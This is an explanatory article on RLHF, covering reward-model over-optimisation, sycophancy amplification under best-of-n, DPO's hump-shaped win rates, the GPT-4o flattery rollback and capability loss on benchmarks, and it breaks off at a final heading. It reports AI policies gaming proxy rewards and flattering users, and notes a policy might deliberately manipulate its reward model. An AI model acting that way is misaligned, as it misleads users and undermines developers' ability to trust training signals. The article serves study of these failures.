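# Over-optimisation of learned reward models and loss of general capability during fine-tuning

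## How a model is fine-tuned against a learned reward

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of fine-tuning, a second network called the reward model gives each response a score that predicts how much people would like it. Training then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

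Fine-tuning against a learned reward can go wrong in two ways. The score can keep rising after the responses have begun to get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The model can also get worse at tasks the score doesn't measure. Papers on alignment training often call this general capability loss the "alignment tax". The two failures have different causes, and developers need different tests to find them.

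### From predicting text to scoring it

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, mostly text from the web. Given the prompt "Write a short email asking my landlord to fix the heating," a pretrained model may continue with an email, or with five more requests of the same kind, because web pages contain lists of requests too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a pretrained model might continue a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

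Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly deals with this. People write example responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those examples. After this training, a model answers the landlord prompt with an email. The classic documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

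SFT gives the model one response to copy, but doesn't show it which of two acceptable responses is better or what to avoid. Human comparisons provide this information. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already used them for summaries of Reddit posts, with people choosing the better of two summaries. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The whole dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

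The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. To connect that number to human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

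Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose a labeller prefers a courteous email to a curt one, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.82 for the labeller's choice and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability would be 0.18, the loss would be 1.70, and the correction to the score difference would be about four and a half times as strong.

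The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also constrains scores only through the comparisons in the dataset. The reward model still scores an email unlike any the labellers saw, even though nobody has checked that score.

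InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and predicted the choices of a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. So the reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. These accuracies are averages over ordinary responses, and may not hold for the unusual responses that the next step tends to find.

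### Optimising the score

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no new human labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts from customers. At each step the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) produces an email. The reward model scores it, and the optimiser changes the policy's weights. The basic update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

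where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the response scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. This kind of training is on-policy, since the current policy writes the responses it learns from. SFT usually works from a fixed set of texts written by someone or something else.

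Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, uses a separate network, the value model, to estimate the expected eventual reward from each point in the response. PPO also limits the size of each update. If the limit is 20% and a token has a positive advantage, PPO stops raising its probability once the token is 1.2 times as probable as when the policy sampled it. But this limit is relative to the policy of a few steps earlier, so hundreds of small updates can still add up to a large move away from the starting model.

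*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model to save memory. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expected score. If four emails score 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.5. Subtracting it from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.79, gives advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If all four emails had the same score, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

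Best-of-n sampling also optimises a reward, but without training. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores. The weights never change, so turning the procedure off restores the original model exactly. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for RLHF, and it will be useful below for distinguishing over-optimisation from loss of general capability.

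### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Because RLHF starts from a model that already works, developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy, and track how far training has moved the policy from that copy. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Imagine that the landlord prompt has only three possible responses, and that training has made the third one popular:

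| Response | Reference policy Q | Trained policy P | P log(P/Q) | Q log(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous email | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.26 | 0.99 |
| Curt email | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, flattering email | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.49 | −0.12 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.87 |

The divergence between the two policies is 1.23 nats with the trained policy first and 0.87 nats with the reference policy first. The values differ because the first calculation averages over the trained policy's responses, so a formerly rare response that has become common counts heavily, while the second averages over the reference policy's responses.

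The gap can be far larger than this. Suppose training had instead removed the long email entirely, leaving probabilities of 0.79, 0.21 and 0. The divergence would be 0.05 nats with the trained policy first and infinite with the reference policy first. A policy can therefore stop producing a rare output, even one worth keeping, while barely increasing the divergence measured with the trained policy first.

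RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which puts the trained policy first. A developer can easily estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to them. RLHF runs commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to penalise drift. SFT involves the opposite direction, the forward KL. Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the example responses to the policy, plus a constant that training cannot change. Those example responses may be very different from anything the model would have written itself.

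### When a program can check the answer

Some rewards can be computed without a learned model. If a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final answer and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests. Developers call these verifiable rewards, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on them as the method of choice for drawing out reasoning ability. Training uses the same algorithms as with learned rewards, including PPO and GRPO.

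*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for a verifiable reward wherever the task allows one. A program takes little compute, gives consistent results and isn't affected by flattery, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. This seems right, but a program checks only what somebody wrote into it. Lambert's example of a coding reward tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and wrong values for all others would pass.

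Open-ended requests like the landlord email have no correct answer to check a response against, so developers still need learned judgement, either from a reward model or, more recently, from a language model that grades responses against written criteria. Many current models go through several kinds of training. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. So a finding about forgetting under verifiable rewards, or under SFT, may not carry over to RLHF, even when the models seem similar.

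### Two separate failures

Developers check whether a model has kept its general abilities by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of scoring. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and the WMT datasets test translation. A broad suite of benchmarks covers many such skills.

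The reward in RLHF scores only the responses to the training prompts, and only on whatever made labellers prefer one response to another, so it does not measure these skills. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's customer prompts, while classification and question answering, the staples of public benchmarks at the time, made up about 18%. When a model is fine-tuned on emails, the reward does not score its French translation. But the same weights produce both, so an update that improves the emails can make the translation worse without lowering the reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell on several public benchmarks after RLHF.

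Lambert notes that a change in prompt format alone can take a model's benchmark performance from 60% to nearly zero. A falling score may therefore mean that the model has lost a skill, or just that it now phrases its answers in a way the scoring program does not recognise.

Over-optimisation affects the task that training rewards. The reward model's score is a proxy reward for the real quality of the response, which researchers call the gold reward. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. A statistical treatment that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains how this can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average. Optimisation concentrates on the responses that the reward model overrates most, so errors that are small on average become large on the responses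 the policy learns to produce. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not rule out over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation can occur without any loss of general capability, as in this invented example. A developer fine-tunes a model to write letters and emails. Labellers liked courtesy, and the reward model learned to score compliments and length as signs of it. During training, a tenant's email to a landlord about the heating grows to five paragraphs, and its reward score rises throughout. Tenants like the early changes but later complain because the request is now in the fourth paragraph. The developer runs the full benchmark suite and finds every score unchanged from before training.

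Now suppose the reward model judges emails very well. The score and the tenants' ratings rise together until the end of the run, and the final emails are the best the model has written. But the model's accuracy on a French translation benchmark has dropped from 80% to 70%, so it has lost general capability without over-optimisation. A more accurate reward model for emails would not have revealed this loss, because the original already judged emails well.

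Best-of-n can cause over-optimisation but not loss of general capability. With a large enough n, it can select emails that the reward model badly overrates. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot damage the model's ability to translate.

The literature often uses "over-optimisation" more loosely than this. Lambert defines it much as above, but elsewhere in the same book applies it to a model that has learned too much from one reward and got worse outside its training distribution, which is closer to general capability loss. This matters in practice because a remedy that works on one failure may do little for the other.

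## When a rising reward score stops meaning better answers

To show over-optimisation, researchers usually plot the average proxy reward and the average gold reward against the amount of optimisation. They might measure that amount by the number of training steps, the KL divergence from the reference policy, or n in best-of-n sampling. Over-optimisation starts where the gold reward begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

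A gap can open between the two curves while answers are still improving. If the reward model for the tenants' emails predicted twice the improvement that tenants noticed, more optimisation would still produce better emails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiments that most later work builds on. They sometimes measure over-optimisation by the gap and sometimes by where the gold reward peaks. The distinction is useful because ordinary noise in a reward model can explain the gap but not the fall in gold reward after the peak.

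### Why noise alone predicts no decline

Suppose a response's gold reward $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ are independent and Gaussian, with averages of zero and variances $v_X$ and $v_Z$. The proxy reward is their sum. Among responses with a proxy reward of $c$, the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{v_X}{v_X+v_Z}.$$

A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, in proportion to the variance of each. If the variances are equal, luck accounts for half of a high score on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

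With both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average gold reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, these averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Choosing from 1,000 responses with a perfect reward model would give an average gold reward of 3.24, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 29%. The best of 1,000 is still much better than the best of 16. The right-hand side of the formula rises with $c$, so higher-scoring responses are always better on average, and a larger sample only moves the choice towards higher scores.

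Gao and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian errors, and approximately for small bounded ones. Since they observed gold rewards that fell, they conclude that their reward models' errors must have had some other form. (Heavy-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are much more common than under a Gaussian, matter for the KL penalty and come up again below.)

An imperfect reward model does not always cause the gold reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the gold reward. Best-of-n makes answers worse only if the responses with the very highest proxy scores are worse on average than those scoring a little lower. Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that the gold curve can take as n grows: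 it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their abstract describes the rise and fall as "inevitable" for a broad class of methods, but that is too strong, because their theorem also allows the curve to rise throughout.

### Unfamiliar responses and exploitable features

Responses can get worse at the highest reward scores when optimisation moves them outside the range that the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If the longer answer was better in every comparison labellers saw, the reward model scores longer answers higher, which is right for those comparisons. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length is useless or harmful. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expect that failures of this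 kind, on unfamiliar responses, caused most of the decline in their experiments.

Length can also mislead a reward model on the kinds of text it was trained on. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality in the training data, but padding an email adds length without adding information. If the padding is harmless, it acts much like noise, wasting some of the optimisation without lowering quality. Quality declines when the padding itself annoys people, as it did when the tenant's request ended up in the fourth paragraph.

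Flattery is a harder case, because the labellers may like it too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If labellers favour responses that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Optimisation then amplifies this if agreeing responses are over-represented among the high scorers. For best-of-n, they prove that the share of responses with any given feature changes by exactly

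$$n \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher, and the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. When n is large, $U^{n-1}$ is close to zero except for the very highest scorers, so only those matter.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of a model's emails are flattering, but among the top 1% by reward score the share is 60%. Best-of-16 picks from that top 1% about 15% of the time, which raises the share of flattering emails in its output to 17%. The share rises to 42% with n = 100 and 60% with n = 1,000. A developer who looked only at ordinary samples would still see flattery in 10% of emails. The effect also depends on the reference policy, because best-of-n can't select flattering emails if the policy never produces them.

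### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with people requires many fresh human judgements for each point on a curve. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

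They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy, already trained with SFT, against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning (PPO). The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one sweep of penalty strengths. Because the gold reward model could easily score any response, they could follow both curves far past the peak.

The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

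The gold reward model rated the pothole above the sponge. "Gold" means only that the experiment treats this model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold curves with a pair of simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. Then

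$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad \text{for best-of-}n,$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d) \qquad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The α and β coefficients come from fitting the curves to measured gold rewards. Roughly, α is how much gold reward increases with the first bit of optimisation, and β is how quickly the returns deteriorate. The literature also uses β for the strength of a KL penalty, which is a different quantity. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise lowers α and that failures on unfamiliar responses account for most of β.

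To find the best-of-n peak, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. This gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. It falls to 0.75 at 9 nats, and at 16 nats the responses are no better than the initial policy's. For reinforcement learning, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and the whole gain is gone at 55 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d.

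The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. They are less confident in the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite slope at zero and so probably fails for very small changes to the policy. They tried alternatives without this flaw, but those either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

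### From n to nats

Gao and colleagues did not have to measure the KL divergence of best-of-n, because it has a formula. Rank all the reference policy's responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform. The highest of n samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ for those responses is $-1/n$, which gives

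$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last column of this table applies the invented best-of-n coefficients from above.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward if α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak, at 4 nats, corresponds to n = 147. Divergence grows so slowly with n that losing the whole gain, at 16 nats, would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n with a modest n is therefore fairly safe in this example, because the divergence stays small.

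Strictly, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a counterexample with two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The derivation above assumes that no response is drawn twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so for n = 1,000, δ must be far below one in a million to keep the error small. Emails meet this condition easily, since a text of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, but one-word answers do not.

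These figures are KL divergences with the trained policy as the first argument, as is usual in RLHF. For the reverse order, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \log n$, which is already 12.2 nats at n = 16.

A given divergence in nats also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. A divergence that is safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to when to stop a PPO run.

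### The effect of reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models did better, and the improvement was regular enough to predict. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as size increased. Even a small fall in β changes the peak substantially, because the peak depends on it exponentially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

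More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. In one test, a single pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found a simple rule for how the coefficients depended on reward model size, but not for how they depended on the amount of data.

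More surprisingly, policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. However, they compared only two sizes, and they warn that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow these curves at all.

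Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If a developer splits a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. In the worked example, four rounds would add 1.88 to a peak of 1.36. This gain looks too large, and it can't grow with $k$ forever. They did not test the prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when each round is short.

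### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The missing rule for data arrived four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a budget of K nats, the gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the gold reward, is at most

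$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound has two parts. The first comes from the KL budget. If rewards are Gaussian, a policy that moves K nats from its starting distribution can raise its average reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. (Best-of-1,000 sampling with a perfect reward model gains 3.24, close to its maximum of 3.44.) The second comes from the data. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above average.

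Aouad and colleagues also show how to get within a constant factor of this bound. They recommend setting K to about log(pM), because a smaller budget gives up possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps little because of the logarithm. Ten times as many comparisons raise the recommended budget by only 2.3 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

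To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a plain log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the researchers added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxy sizes, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better.

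The advice on budgets is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Even with p = 1, the paper's upper and lower bounds allow a sensible budget anywhere from about 6 to 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. The theory also assumes that a reward model learns nothing about a third email from a comparison between two others, whereas real reward models start from pretrained language models and generalise. The formula describes a ceiling that stays flat past the recommended budget, so developers cannot use it to predict how steep the fall will be. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human preferences, so it is not yet known whether the law holds for a PPO run.

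### The same hump without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, both measured against the reference policy. The policy is in effect its own reward model, and its implicit score for a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the penalty strength.

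In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Under weak penalties, most of the largest models did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. IPO was the least affected, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline.

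Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ grows than it is for the exact formula. Smaller models over-optimised more, which seems to contradict the earlier finding on policy size. The likely reason is that under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models had helped in the earlier results too.

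Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose one labeller prefers the courteous email to the curt one and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy is to write one email relative to the other, and it is lowest when both are equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time therefore has the same loss as one that almost never writes either and instead produces the long, flattering email, which was in none of the comparisons. In a small artificial environment, all three methods did move probability onto responses absent from the data.

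### Choosing a reward model by how it holds up

Developers usually pick reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

A more accurate judge sometimes produces a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an on-policy version of DPO, in which a language model judged pairs of newly generated stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the immediate judges produced policies with a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.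 Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing an average of 130 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), compared with 60 for policies trained with immediate judges. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

The gold judge's ratings in this study may be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an immediate judge's best policy began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. When a different model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred the immediate judge's stories in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Some of the apparent success under the gold reward may be over-optimisation that the gold judge can't detect.

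Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use Gao and colleagues' curves to test reward models. They fit the best-of-n formula to a reward model's own scores and to the gold rewards, then divide the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve. A result of zero means that the reward model's scores accurately tracked the gold rewards. They applied this test to 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer can serve as the gold reward. The measure predicted the results of PPO training well, with an r² above 0.7. However, it measures the gap between the curves, so a reward model could do badly on it without causing any decline in the gold reward.

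The test also requires more than 500,000 model responses per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a benchmark that would predict its results with less computation, and tried 16 designs. One design, like an existing benchmark, paired human-written solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4, and it barely predicted the test's results (r² of 0.03 or less). The wrong answers were typically much longer, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Designs that compared several right and wrong answers from many different models reached an r² as high as 0.94. But some of the designs that best predicted the over-optimisation measure were worse than others at predicting PPO results, and Kim and colleagues advise against treating their measure as a target.

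### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known suspected case in a deployed product is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

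OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

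OpenAI's experience supports part of the over-optimisation account. The company trained a model on a signal that partly rewarded agreeableness, got more agreeableness than it wanted, and missed the problem because its metrics looked fine. Shapira and colleagues describe how such a signal could have this effect.

OpenAI's accounts don't show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because neither includes a curve showing that the model first improved under the new reward and then got worse as training went on. The new mix of rewards may have been worse from the first step, in which case there was no good point at which to stop. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. It calls its explanation an early assessment.

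It is also unclear which gold reward fell. If the gold reward is what users prefer in a short trial, it may well have risen. It fell only by a standard closer to users' long-term interests. Gao and colleagues left this mismatch between labels and what people really want out of their experiment. Ratings of earlier checkpoints from the same training run, for both usefulness and sycophancy, would show whether the model had passed a peak, but OpenAI's accounts don't include any.

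## Loss of abilities that the reward does not measure

Even a run that stops at the peak of the gold reward can leave a model worse at other tasks.

To measure general capability loss, developers compare two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on a benchmark. If $S_b(\theta)$ is the score on benchmark $b$ of the model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L_b = S_b(\theta_{\text{before}}) - S_b(\theta_{\text{after}}).$$

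Papers disagree about which model counts as "before" when calculating how much ability was lost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the model after SFT. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a finished reasoning model that has not yet had safety training. A developer who wants to know what RLHF did needs the checkpoint from just before RLHF, while someone choosing between the pretrained model and the final one needs the pretrained baseline. These two baselines can give very different answers, as the InstructGPT results below show.

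A finding of no loss also applies only to the benchmarks tested. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used benchmarks to check whether its training methods harmed mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction-following, but acknowledges that the methods may have harmed something they did not measure.

Some definitions of the tax assume that the loss always occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against treating the loss as unavoidable, because the studies usually cited as evidence for it measure different things. The second view seems the better starting point, since some models have lost almost no general performance.

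### The InstructGPT measurements

The best-known figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each RLHF run used 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, with a light KL penalty (β = 0.02). The table gives their 175-billion-parameter results with few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples before the real question. The PPO column is the version of RLHF without any pretraining text. (The models they call InstructGPT also trained on such text, which reversed much of the loss.)

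| Benchmark | How the model answers | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | GPT-3 to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | Writes | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.80 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | Writes | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | −14.4 |
| WMT 2015 (French to English) | Writes | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.35 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | Writes | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | −9.38 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | Writes | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.49 |
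| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | Chooses | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 |
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | Chooses | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | Chooses | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | +9.7 |

The units differ between rows, and the WSC figure is noisy because the test has only 104 questions. But all the large losses are on tasks where the model had to write the answer itself. On HellaSwag, SST and RTE, where the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to fixed options, the PPO model lost little or gained. The pattern is the same without solved examples. The model improved at summarisation, which also requires writing, but the training prompts included requests for summaries.

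### How much of the loss came from RLHF
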